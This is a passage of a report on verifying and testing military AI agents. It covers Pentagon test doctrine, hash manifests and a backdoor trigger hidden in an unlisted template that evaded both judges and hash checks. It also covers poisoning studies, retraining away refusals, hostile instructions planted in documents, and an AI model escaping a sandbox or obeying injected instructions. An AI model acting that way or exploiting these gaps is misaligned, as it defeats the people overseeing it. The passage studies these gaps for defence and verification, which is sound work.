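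*Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether someone who sees only a system's outputs would notice that one of its parts had changed. The paper calls the failure to notice "deployment-integrity blindness."

Their agents had six parts: the model, the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the document search, the supporting software, and a final step that edits the model's text. The researchers made six altered versions, changing one part in each. One version used a smaller model, another had an unauthorised instruction in the prompt, and a third described a restricted tool as safe. The original and the altered versions each did 120 invented tasks, such as answering factual questions, choosing a tool or keeping a secret. Nine runs with different models and random seeds produced 7,560 answers.

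| Part that the researchers altered | Answers accepted by fixed rules | Answers accepted by GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 99.7% |
| Model | 95.2% | 98.6% |
| System prompt | 95.3% | 99.4% |
| Tool descriptions | 92.7% | 95.0% |
| Document search | 89.0% | 94.6% |
| Supporting software | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| Final editing step | 61.9% | 77.4% |
| Average of the six alterations | 88.6% | 94.1% |

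GPT-5-nano, the strongest judge, accepted more answers from altered agents than the fixed rules did. It also accepted more answers from the unaltered agent, which explains some of the increase. Still, the difference between altered and unaltered agents shrank from 9 points under the rules to less than 6 under GPT-5-nano.

The judges' job was to mark answers, and most of the altered agents' answers were good, so the judges were not exactly wrong. With one pair of models, the substitute outscored the model it replaced. Judges caught an alteration when a task happened to probe it. For example, the fixed rules rejected every answer that the agent with the altered editing step gave to a secret-keeping task. Asking GPT-5-nano to look for signs of tampering didn't help. It flagged 54.0% of answers from the unaltered agent and 52.6% from the one with the altered prompt.

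In another experiment, the researchers hid an instruction in the prompt that took effect only when a certain word appeared. On ordinary tasks, an agent built on a 7-billion-parameter model always made the same decisions as the unaltered agent. On 58 tasks that contained the word, 81% of its answers were harmful.

Su and colleagues prove that running more ordinary tests cannot solve this. Let ε be the average difference between the two systems' outputs on test inputs, from 0 if they always behave alike to 1 if they never do. After N tests, a judge's chance of correctly flagging the altered system exceeds its chance of wrongly flagging the original by at most N × ε. If the alteration affects one test input in 10,000, 1,000 tests give the judge an advantage of at most 10 percentage points. If it affects none, ε is zero and no number of tests gives the judge an advantage.

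A manifest avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on outputs. It lists the parts of a system with a hash for each. The researchers compared the manifest of the declared agent with one computed from the running agent. Every altered agent failed the comparison before answering any questions, and the mismatch showed which part had been altered. Detection was almost certain because the manifest listed the parts that the researchers altered.

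The hash check missed changes to parts that the manifest did not list. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 changed a third of the outputs but none of the hashes. When the researchers hid the trigger instruction in the unlisted template that formats messages for the model, the agent passed both the judges and the hash check, then gave harmful answers to 86% of the trigger tasks. The hash check also flagged harmless edits, including a reworded prompt that changed no decisions.

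The experiments used invented tasks and models of at most 20 billion parameters, and the researchers did not test forged manifests. Forgery is the main worry for a rival state because the declaring state's own computers would calculate the hashes. A dishonest operator could report the expected hashes unless hardware outside the operator's control signs them.

### Testing with and without safeguards

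Even with an honest manifest, testers still have to decide which version of the system to examine. They can test it with its safeguards in place, as users encounter it, or without them, to find out what it could do if the safeguards failed. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a post for the research organisation FAR.AI, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should run both tests and publish both results. At the time, most companies published only one.

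To illustrate the point, they tested four older models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured the models' knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough to avoid refusals. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% correctly, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 45%. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with half of them, while o1 and Gemini each complied with fewer than 15%. By refusal rate alone, o1 and Gemini look equally safe, but a thief who stole the weights and removed the refusals would get much more chemistry knowledge from o1 than from Gemini.

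Testing a model with its safeguards on can also understate its abilities, because it may refuse questions it could answer. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI studied gpt-oss-120b before its public release. On one set of open-ended biology questions, the model scored zero because it refused to answer. The researchers then rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly 0%, and trained it further on biology with a web browser. The retrained model scored higher than human experts on the same questions.

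The retrained model was a different file from the original, with a different hash, so a certificate for weights that reports both kinds of test must name both files. For a classified system, the version without safeguards may be closer to what the operator runs, as with the analyst agent whose service dropped the classifiers. FitzGerald and colleagues counted blank replies separately from refusals because the blanks probably came from filters outside the model, which a military customer could remove more easily than behaviour stored in the weights.

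Bowen and colleagues recommend that governments' AI security institutes get access to models without safeguards. A company might give its own government this access, but is unlikely to give it to a rival government.

### Can the weights themselves be safe?

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) reject most certificates for weights in principle, arguing that it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people use it. A phishing email is an ordinary email with a malicious attachment. The model is not shown the attachment, so to refuse to write phishing emails it would have to refuse to write emails. The analyst agent has the same difficulty with a request to find a named person, who might be an enemy commander or a journalist.

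They limit the argument mostly to misuse and admit exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. In a reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), O'Keefe accepts many of their points but objects to the blanket rule. He thinks some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that deciding which takes judgement.

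The best evidence for O'Keefe's view comes from models that lack a dangerous ability. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on data without biology texts that could help someone make a weapon. When they tried to teach the models the missing knowledge, the protection withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of relevant text. Earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps. An operator could not undo this protection by rewriting a prompt or switching off a classifier, so it is a property of the weights in a way that refusals are not.

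The models could use the missing knowledge when it was in the prompt, where a search tool would put it, and none of the defences in the study withstood retraining combined with supplied documents. This gap in the protection matters for intelligence work because a service with files on foreign weapons programmes could supply such documents every day. A tester could certify that the weights lack this knowledge, but not that a system built on them is unable to help make a weapon.

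The filtering also has to be thorough. OpenAI cut the amount of biology text in several of gpt-oss's training datasets by about half, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on its biology scores. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had only 6.9 billion parameters, so the method still needs to be tested on frontier models.

Testers can also certify that an ability is missing after trying hard to produce it. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They retrained gpt-oss for biology and hacking, with tools, and it still did worse overall than OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. A rival state would find this kind of claim especially useful, because it covers many possible systems and depends less on what the operator declares. But its reliability depends on how hard the testers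 tried. OpenAI tripled Sol's game score with two settings, and someone may later invent a scaffold that brings out an ability the testers missed, without changing the weights.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for behaviour, which depends heavily on an agent's instructions and tools. A verifying state would therefore want one certificate for the weights, covering the most the model could do, and another for the system, describing how it behaves in use.

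| Certificate | Claim it can support | Changes that void the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The operator holds the file that the testers examined | Any retraining, compression or other edit to the file |
| Weights | The file lacks certain dangerous knowledge | Retraining that supplies it; a search tool that supplies it leaves the claim true but much less useful |
| Weights | Testers with a stated budget could not bring out a dangerous ability, even with retraining and tools | Better scaffolds or training methods, new data, a larger budget |
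| Weights | The model refuses certain requests in chat under a stated system prompt | Retraining, extra weights loaded beside the file, a new system prompt, a new kind of attack |
| System | The agent fails less often than a stated rate on tasks like those in the test | A change to any part, longer runs, new kinds of task or document |
| System | The safeguards stop a stated share of forbidden actions | A weaker or missing safeguard, a new model, a new kind of attack |
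| System | The running parts match the declared ones | A change to any listed part, even a harmless one; unlisted parts can change without detection |

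## How do armed forces test AI for operational use?

Armed forces were certifying whole systems long before they had AI. Military testers examine a new system twice, once against its specifications and once in the hands of its users, because a system can pass the first test and fail the second. A radar that meets its specifications on a workbench can still fail at sea, where the ship rolls, salt gets into the housing, and the sailor at the screen has been awake for 20 hours.

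### Two kinds of test

Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building a system. Testers check it against its specifications and report problems to the designers while repairs are still cheap. In operational testing, which comes later, soldiers or analysts like the eventual users work with the system under conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. American evaluators then judge whether it helps a unit do its job, whether the unit can keep it running, and whether it would survive an attack.

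For the analyst agent, developmental testers might check that the document search returns the right files and that the agent sends no message without approval. Operational testers would give the agent to a real night shift for several weeks, with missing data and a simulated crisis. They might find that the agent meets its specification but tired analysts approve whatever it drafts.

Militaries have different people run the earlier and later tests. The office that buys a system has a reason to interpret unclear results favorably, because its budget and schedule depend on the outcome. In the United States, separate operational test agencies run the later tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), a post that Congress created in 1983, oversees the most important of these and reports to both Congress and the defense secretary, so a bad result can reach people who did not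 order the system.

### The Pentagon's rules for AI

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers the operational testing of AI. Developers use training data to build a model, validation data to tune it, and a test set to measure the result. They share the test set with the government's testers, who also hold an independent dataset. The developers never see this dataset, so they can't fit the model to it, on purpose or by accident. The dataset must resemble real operations, share no items with the other sets, and include examples unlike the training data.

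Testers must also define the operational space, which is the range of conditions the system will work in, and support any performance claim with evidence from across that space. One suggested check is whether combinations of features that occur in the field also occur in the test data. A test set with images of snow and images taken at night, but none of snow at night, would do badly on this check. Program managers must write down the criteria for running new tests after fielding. Testers must detect changes in the incoming data in good time and support ways to return to an earlier version if performance drops. The manual applies even to secret programs under special access controls, which add to the ordinary secrecy rules.

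These rules would suit the analyst agent fairly well, but the manual does not apply to generative AI. It also excludes reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward that developers also use for language models. The Pentagon considered test procedures most mature for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and promised to update the manual when procedures for other kinds of AI mature. Although the manual excludes generative models, it lists hallucinations, a typical fault of such models, among the problems that test plans must account for.

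The Pentagon ran its own tests of Claude despite the exclusion, but a foreign reader cannot look up in the manual what those tests had to include.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains why the usual test methods suit AI poorly. An aircraft has a performance envelope, a range of heights, speeds and weather within which its behaviour changes gradually. Engineers also know where it will change suddenly, as it does near the speed of sound. Testers can therefore try a number of points inside the envelope and estimate what happens between them. A machine-learning model can fail at scattered points all over its range after tiny changes in the input, and usually no theory predicts where. Estimating between test points makes the model look more predictable than it is. The guidebook advises testers to measure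 average and worst-case performance separately and to search for the worst cases.

The guidebook's section on data says that measures of how well the data match the expected operating environment are "generally lacking", so experts have to rely on judgement until later tests. Testers therefore usually have no measured value for B, the limit in the earlier calculation on how much more common any input is in deployment than in testing. The guidebook describes the testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy" and leaves the details to future editions.

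### Weapons and the tools that advise on them

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, has stricter rules. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) reprints its definitions and test requirements. An autonomous weapon is one that, after someone activates it, can choose and attack targets without further human action. Senior officials must review such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. After the first operational test, testers must check that critical safety features still work whenever the weapon is changed. If the change creates a new operating state, such as a different search mode, they must also test the weapon in that state.

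The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues that the directive does not cover decision-support tools, and the definitions support this reading. A program that proposes targets does not attack them, and as long as an officer selects the target, the weapon that fires is at most semi-autonomous. The directive covers that weapon but not the software that put the target on the officer's list. The autonomy guidebook recommends the directive's principles for autonomous systems other than weapons, but its scope excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act".

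The Pentagon is building more such aids. In June 2026 it launched Agent Network, whose agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) notes that the launch announcement promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". If the agents run on generative models and only present options, none of the documents in the table specifies what that testing should involve.

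| | Manual 5000.101 | AI guidebook | Directive 3000.09 and the autonomy guidebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Binding | Advice | Binding directive, advisory guidebook |
| Representative data | A realistic dataset that developers never see | Comparison of the data with the expected environment, partly by expert judgement | Realistic tests; software that staff can quickly reprogram on new data |
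| Operating conditions | A defined operational space, with evidence from across it | Separate results for average and worst-case performance | Realistic conditions, including possible enemy action |
| Retesting after change | Written criteria that trigger new tests | New checks of the data and model, depending on the change | Checks on safety features; tests of each new operating state |
| Monitoring in use | A monitoring plan and detection of changes in the data | Continuous measurement, with thresholds for stepping in | Monitoring for changes that call for more tests |
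| Generative decision aids | Excluded | Left to later editions | Outside the scope |

The manual was still in force in July 2026, when the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications* listed it with its original date and no amendments. By then it had excluded generative AI for 19 months, during which American forces had used Claude in a war. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* of DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, still listed the AI guidebook in June 2026. When the guidebook was written, a new general instruction on developmental testing was expected soon, but the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual from February, still cites the old instruction as its authority. More changes are likely, because DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) announces a plan to "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals.

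### Britain and other states

Many governments have endorsed similar principles in a 2023 declaration on responsible military use of AI. The signatories say that military AI should have well-defined uses, undergo rigorous testing throughout its life, and allow operators to switch it off when it misbehaves. The autonomy guidebook counts 58 endorsements, including those of Britain, France, Japan and Australia, but none from Russia, China, India or Pakistan.

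Britain puts more weight on the reasoning behind a test result. Its defence safety standard, Def Stan 00-56, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. A safety case must justify the step from the test results to the intended use, which a test report can omit. For AI agents, that step is the weak part of the argument.

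### Eight assumptions behind military tests

Richard and colleagues studied how AI agents are tested for command and control, the work of directing forces and adjusting plans as events unfold. They reviewed 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 test practices, such as a method, a metric or a required procedure. They also interviewed a dozen people from military testing, procurement, AI evaluation and policy. For each practice, they asked what a tester has to assume about the system for the result to be meaningful.

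The paper identifies eight assumptions, and seven common properties of agents weaken all of them. The examples in the table are adapted from the paper's invented scenarios.

| What testers assume | What agents do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| They can sort behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | Devise new actions | Two proposals to reassign a unit look alike, but one leaves the main attack unprotected |
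| They know which inputs the system will receive | Choose their own sources | An agent decides which ships' sensors to query |
| The set of connected systems and tools is fixed | Gain new tools and connections after approval | An ally joins the network with its own rules on the use of force |
| Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | Build on their own earlier steps, so small differences grow | Two staffs give an agent the same problem and get different plans |
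| Results stay valid until someone changes the system | Remember earlier sessions | An agent passes its own guesses from one watch to the next |
| The goal stays the same | Adjust priorities without instructions | A new priority could reflect fresh intelligence or a misread order |
| The behaviour of the parts predicts that of the whole | Delegate work to other agents | Supply and strike plans each make sense but assume different timetables |
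| A person can understand the system and stop it in time | Combine several of these properties, often at high speed | An officer approves a stream of proposals by routine |

An assurance case, like a British safety case, consists of claims about a system, evidence from tests, and an argument that connects them. Richard and colleagues conclude that the argument is the part that agents weaken most. Testers can complete every required procedure and record the results honestly, but the results may still not support a claim about the agent in service.

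### One assumption in detail

Richard and colleagues built a matrix to find these weaknesses. For each assumption, it lists the usual test methods, what those methods take for granted, how agents violate the assumption, and what could go wrong in command. One example is evidence currency, their term for how long evidence stays valid.

Armed forces usually freeze the model, track its versions, and retest it whenever someone declares a change. This is based on the assumption that a system nobody has changed still behaves as it did in the test.

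An agent with a memory violates this. Suppose an agent keeps a shared picture of the sea and air around a group of warships and carries it over from one watch to the next. At eight in the evening it notices a slow radar contact, infers that the contact is a fishing boat, and stores the inference beside the radar reading. The officer who takes over at midnight sees "fishing boat" and cannot tell that nobody has seen one. The agent may also monitor the contact less closely than it would have in testing, when its memory was empty. After a month at sea, it could be acting on thousands of such inferences.

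The agent's memory has changed since certification, but the model, prompt and software have not, so nothing triggers a new test and the records still list the certified system. Officers on successive watches now share a more consistent picture but have less basis for deciding how far to trust it. Clearing the memory at each change of watch would restore the tested system, but it would also remove the reason for having the agent.

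A manifest like the one Su and colleagues tested would not solve this problem. If the manifest leaves out the memory, the hashes still match when the agent's behaviour changes. If it includes the memory, the hash stops matching whenever the agent stores something new.

Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen twin, a copy of the agent as it was at certification. Testers would replay a sample of live inputs to the twin and compare its answers with those of the agent at sea. They would first need to measure how much two runs of the same copy differ, which they could do by repeating tasks with the memory held fixed. A larger difference between the agent at sea and the twin would prompt an investigation. Testers could then alter individual memories to see which ones changed the agent's behaviour. They would still have to judge whether the agent had learned something useful or gone wrong,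 and nobody has yet set a threshold for withdrawing an agent's approval over such a change.

### Narrower claims that tests could support

Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrower claims if the methods for them mature. A service might claim only that the analyst agent is fit to draft assessments from certain kinds of document on one network. It could also claim that software blocks any outgoing message that lacks a recorded approval. Testers can show that such a rule holds more easily than they can show that the agent has good judgement, because a program can check each tool call before it takes effect.

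Testers could also report how much the agent's work varies between runs of the same task. They could grade the steps the agent took as well as its answer, since a sound assessment might rest on a file the agent wasn't authorized to open. People can't review every step, so testers would probably use other models as graders. Richard and colleagues consider these graders better suited to finding cases for people to review than to certification. They cite experiments in which such graders changed their verdicts when someone reworded the grading instructions without changing their meaning.

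They did not assess how to test whether people can supervise an agent, and they call this the largest gap. A high approval rate is hard to interpret, because officers approve more proposals both when an agent is reliable and when they have stopped checking closely. Richard and colleagues recommend recording how often officers reject proposals and why. Without such records, the US military's statement that humans make the final decisions is evidence that a person is present, but not that the person exercises any control.

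The study relies mainly on public documents and acknowledges that classified programs may already have closed some of the gaps. It infers most of the weaknesses by comparing the properties of agents with descriptions of test methods, without testing an agent. Its interviewees were chosen through personal connections. Its findings are therefore stronger evidence of what published doctrine lacks than of how badly any particular military agent performs.

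### The dispute over rigour

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, and her colleagues argue that evaluations of foundation models (large general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT) fall short of the engineering that defence systems normally require. In nuclear and defence engineering, people first decide how much risk is tolerable in a particular use, as they did for the protection computer at Sizewell B, and then have to produce evidence that the system stays within that limit. Evaluators of foundation models more often report benchmark scores, or whether a red team found a dangerous ability, without tying either to a tolerable failure rate. Khlaaf and her colleagues fear that armed forces will accept these results as proof of safety and lower their own standards.

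It is hard to set a limit on failures for open-ended intelligence work because two experts may disagree about whether an assessment was a failure. This is a reason to give the agent narrower tasks, on which failures are easier to count, not to approve the broad task on weaker evidence.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 ranks delay as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. This is persuasive for an agent that saves an analyst two hours a night and makes mistakes that are easy to spot, because each month of testing means losing those hours. The delay matters more if a rival already has a similar tool. The ranking is less persuasive for a system that sends thousands of possible targets to a few reviewers. The Pentagon also needs tests to measure the risks of imperfect alignment before it can compare them with the risks of delay.

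In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered staff cuts at DOT&E, the office best placed to insist on those tests, leaving it with about 45 people, roughly half its previous size. He argued that some of its work was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons. The office keeps its legal duties.

DOT&E now wants to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the divisions between testing by contractors, developmental testers and operational testers. It plans to use data from a system's whole life, including its first months in the field, and to find faults while they are cheap to fix. This suits AI, because one-off tests don't work well for an agent that changes every month. Richard and colleagues also want testing to continue in service. But merging the teams could make testing less independent. A dataset that developers never see is useful only if someone outside the development team holds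 it and can refuse to share it, which is harder when the teams merge and the independent office is short of staff.

### What a rival can infer from published doctrine

If the system were an image classifier on a drone, the Chinese official could learn from these documents what American testers are supposed to have done, including how they should have chosen the data and what should make them test again. The documents are modest evidence that the testers did this, because the rules exist for the Pentagon's own use, and its contractors and Congress can complain when officials ignore them. But the Department of Defense's manual lets DOT&E approve exceptions for the programs it oversees, and an outsider might never hear of one.

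DOT&E also publishes some results in its annual report, which has entries on named programs such as the F-35 fighter and a joint command-and-control system. A foreign government can see which weaknesses the office was willing to publish. It can infer little from a system's absence, because the system may be secret, outside DOT&E's oversight, or untested.

Doctrine covers the analyst agent in far less detail. The manual leaves out generative AI and the directive covers only weapons, so the official cannot infer that the agent passed any particular test. The official also cannot conclude that there were no tests, because the Claude case shows that testing can happen without a published procedure.

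The documents are more useful to the official as a source of questions for the American side. The official could ask who held the test data and whether the developers ever saw it, which conditions the testers defined, whether the agent has kept its memory since the last test, and how often officers reject its proposals and why.

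## Can tests cover inputs chosen by an enemy?

The Pentagon's testing manual calls for data that resemble real operations. In a war, the enemy supplies some of the data a system receives. Its soldiers can change what a drone's camera records, and its officers can write documents for the analyst agent to read. If they have studied the system, they will pick inputs that make it fail.

### Average and worst cases

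A failure rate is how often a system fails on average when inputs arrive by chance, in the proportions the testers assumed. A worst-case claim covers every input of a given kind, including the most damaging one. For example, "The agent misreads fewer than one intercept in 1,000" is an average-case claim. "No intercept can make the agent send a message without an officer's approval" is a worst-case claim, so a single exception refutes it.

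Suppose a program searches satellite images for military vehicles and misses the vehicle in 0.1% of the images that contain one. If its errors are random, every image has a 0.1% chance of fooling it each time. An opponent would gain nothing by studying the program, because no image works better than another. But the error rate would be the same if the program always failed on one image in 1,000 and never on the rest. An opponent who found one of those images could then recreate the scene wherever they wanted to hide a vehicle, and the program would miss it nearly every time.

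An opponent who tries images at random has a 63% chance of finding a bad one within 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance within 3,000. If the opponent then sends only bad images, those images are 1,000 times as common as in testing, so B is 1,000 and the earlier formula gives 1,000 × 0.1%, or 100%.

By the rule of three, 10,000 trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.03%. If that is the true rate, an opponent who makes 10,000 random attempts has a 95% chance of finding a failure. An opponent who knows something about the program will need fewer attempts.

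Language models fall somewhere between the two programs, since they often answer the same prompt differently, as Jensen and colleagues found. This variation gives little protection when the opponent can repeat the input and needs only one success. An input that works half the time has a 99.9% chance of working at least once in ten attempts. Testers can find out which kind of program they have by rerunning each input that caused a failure, but a report that gives only the failure rate omits this information.

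Testers cannot try every input, so they cannot establish by sampling how badly a model's judgement could fail. They can attack the system themselves, but defences that pass fixed tests often fail against testers who adapt their attacks to them.

### Eight Marines and a detector

The defence analyst Paul Scharre gives an example in his book *Four Battlegrounds*, which Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* recounts. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, was developing a robotic system to detect people approaching a squad. A squad of Marines trained it by walking around in front of it for six days. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach and touch the robot without being noticed, and it detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

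More tests with walking Marines would probably have gone well, and the score would have been accurate for them. Scharre uses the story to illustrate distribution shift, but it differs from an ordinary shift, such as nightfall, because the Marines deliberately looked for the system's weaknesses and found some in a day.

A DARPA official told Scharre this anecdote about one exercise, and Scharre warns that it did not reflect what the technology could do by 2023. Engineers could have added boxes and trees to the training data, but the next squad would have thought of something else because, as he put it, "people will always have the ability to evolve".

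### False data and hostile text

The analyst agent reads data that others can fake. For example, ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS), and tracking websites publish the results. SkyTruth's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* (2021) describes simulated positions for a number of ships, including military ones. According to the BBC's *Warship positions faked including UK aircraft carrier*, the analyst Bjorn Bergman found suspected false tracks for nearly 100 naval vessels in less than a year. One appeared to show an American destroyer four nautical miles inside Russian territorial waters. He used satellite images and other data to prove that the tracks of 15 vessels from seven countries were fake.

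The war with Iran has produced new cases. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reported that satellite-navigation interference near the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 made ships falsely appear to sail in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) describes an Iranian tanker with no track record that signalled in November that it had sailed past the American blockade.

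These reports describe trouble for human analysts and don't show how an AI agent would have coped. Testers could find out by planting false tracks in the agent's feed and seeing whether it checks them against another source, as Bergman did. A good result would cover only the kinds of fake the testers had thought of. Testers should also check what the agent stores, because an agent with a memory might go on treating a fake ship as real after the interference stops.

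Text is harder to guard against, because it can contain instructions. An opponent who expects an intelligence service to collect a document can put instructions in it for the AI agent that will read it. OpenAI's long-running model showed this weakness without an opponent when it followed a benchmark's publishing instructions instead of the company's own. There seems to be no well-documented public case of a state planting a document like this for a military agent, though a service that discovered such a document would probably keep it secret.

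### Poisoned training data

An opponent can also plant material in a model's training data so that a particular input later makes the model fail. This can give the model a backdoor, a learned behaviour that stays inactive until a trigger appears in the input, like the instruction that Su and colleagues hid in an agent's prompt.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained 72 models, adding 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents were too few. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training data. Researchers had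 assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where Llama 3.1 learned to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. A chat safety test without the trigger would record the refusals. This matters for the Pentagon's plan to train models on classified data, because an enemy writes some of the material that an intelligence service collects. But Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the feasibility of attacks on fine-tuning data less than that of attacks on text from the public web.

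Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the finding holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Further training on clean data gradually weakened one of the backdoors. Two later papers complicate the idea that the number of poisoned documents needed is constant. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity depends on its size and on how far its training has progressed. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that comments planted in public discussions shifted models towards a favoured answer. Training the models to follow instructions removed much of this effect. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of it, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

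*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) notes that earlier studies of poisoned pretraining data looked only at what chatbots wrote, and asks whether such data can make a deployed agent take a harmful action.

### Jammed links

An opponent who jams a link chooses when data stops arriving. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, a report for the Atlantic Council, Daniels (2026) advises the US military to assume that connections will be poor or nonexistent in most future operations. He expects jamming, cyber attacks and anti-satellite weapons, and recommends testing AI against battlefield conditions that were absent from its training. Leidos and Primer AI, among other companies, supported the report, but events near Hormuz bear out its premise. Schuler reports more than 600 disruptions of satellite navigation there in 24 hours, and a European maritime security centre warned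 that communications and radar were also affected.

To the analyst agent, a search that returns nothing because the link is down may look the same as one that found no ships. The broken link may also cut the agent off from the officer who approves its messages. Tests on a stable network can't show whether the agent would wait, give up or go ahead.

### What DARPA is testing

DARPA runs a programme called SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) to find out how well such attacks work in the field. DARPA's *SABER* distinguishes natural changes in a system's surroundings, which researchers have studied a great deal, from attacks by an adversary who controls the input. Researchers have mostly tested these attacks under controlled conditions, and the agency concludes that the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

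The programme is building a red team to attack self-driving ground vehicles and, later, drones. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testers have focused too much on the model, when an enemy could also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors or the data links. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), each exercise will last at least seven days. The red team will attack with different levels of knowledge about the system, from full access to almost none, and will also try to poison data.

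SABER doesn't cover language models. Bastian says that companies already red-team them but neglect the older kinds of machine learning in battlefield systems. Both efforts could easily miss the analyst agent, because it is a language model and company red teams don't work with its secret tools and data.

So far, the public record of SABER consists mainly of plans and contract awards. BAE Systems received $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May 2026, so the work should continue into 2028. No test results appear to be public, and there may never be many, because the programme is classified Secret and DARPA must approve anything its contractors publish. This secrecy is sensible, since a report on how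 to defeat American drones would help the Chinese military, but it also means that a Chinese official can't use SABER as evidence that the drones are safe.

### When the verifier may be the attacker

A rival state that inspects a military AI system may one day want it to fail, unlike a car inspector, who wants the brakes to work. Testing a system is also good practice for attacking it. When a prospective contractor asked whether SABER could include ways of attacking an adversary's AI-enabled drones, DARPA replied that this was "certainly within scope".

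A thorough test report would list the inputs on which the system failed, and an enemy could use them against it. Disclosing the configuration could do as much harm. Suppose the agent runs on a model that the rival can also obtain, and one input in 1,000 makes it fail. A rival who can try one planted document a day on the real agent needs more than eight years to make 3,000 attempts, and any of them might reveal the plan. With the agent's prompt and tool descriptions, the rival could build its own copy, make ten attempts a second, and finish in five minutes.

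American officials could not fully trust the rival's findings either. If Chinese testers found a document that reliably misled the American agent, they would have a reason to report no problems and save the document for a war. Knowing this, American officials would have a reason to limit what the testers saw, which would make the report less useful to China as well.

The United States and China share some interests. China would want an American system to stop mistaking fishing boats for warships, because the boats might be Chinese. It would be much less eager for the system to spot camouflaged launchers better. Joint tests of false alarms are therefore more plausible than joint tests of missed targets. But a scene that reliably causes a false alarm is also a good decoy, and a third party could use it to start a fight between the two countries.

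Anthropic faced a milder form of this dilemma when it published the poisoning results. It acknowledged that publication might encourage attackers, but argued that defenders would benefit more, partly because an attacker has to plant the documents before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. The argument for openness is weaker for decoys and hostile text, because the defender has already fielded the system and the attacker can read the test report before choosing an input.

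### Claims that hold for any input

Even so, a state could let a rival check worst-case claims about limits outside the model without showing it which inputs to use. A state might claim that its analyst agent has no connection to the network that carries firing orders, or make the narrow claim mentioned earlier, that software blocks unapproved messages. Inspectors could examine the connections and the blocking program without giving the agent a document to read. If the claims are true, they hold even when an enemy has completely deceived the agent.

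An attacker learns from this to target the blocking program and the officer who gives the approvals next. The program may also have flaws, as OpenAI found when its model took an hour to escape from a sandbox. But inspectors can check a short program much more thoroughly than a model with billions of weights.

The declaring state could also report that a red team with stated skills, time and access failed to make the agent do a particular thing, without listing what the team tried. But if the state certifies nine such claims and declines to certify a tenth, the rival can infer that the agent might be made to do the tenth thing.

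Limits on the agent's actions also do not make its assessments more accurate. An agent that cannot send messages can still report a fake tanker in the morning summary, and the officer who reads it can order a ship to intercept. Inspecting the agent's permissions would not reveal this weakness. Testing the agent with false tracks might, but the rival would then know which ones work.

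## What changes when AI systems are connected to each other?

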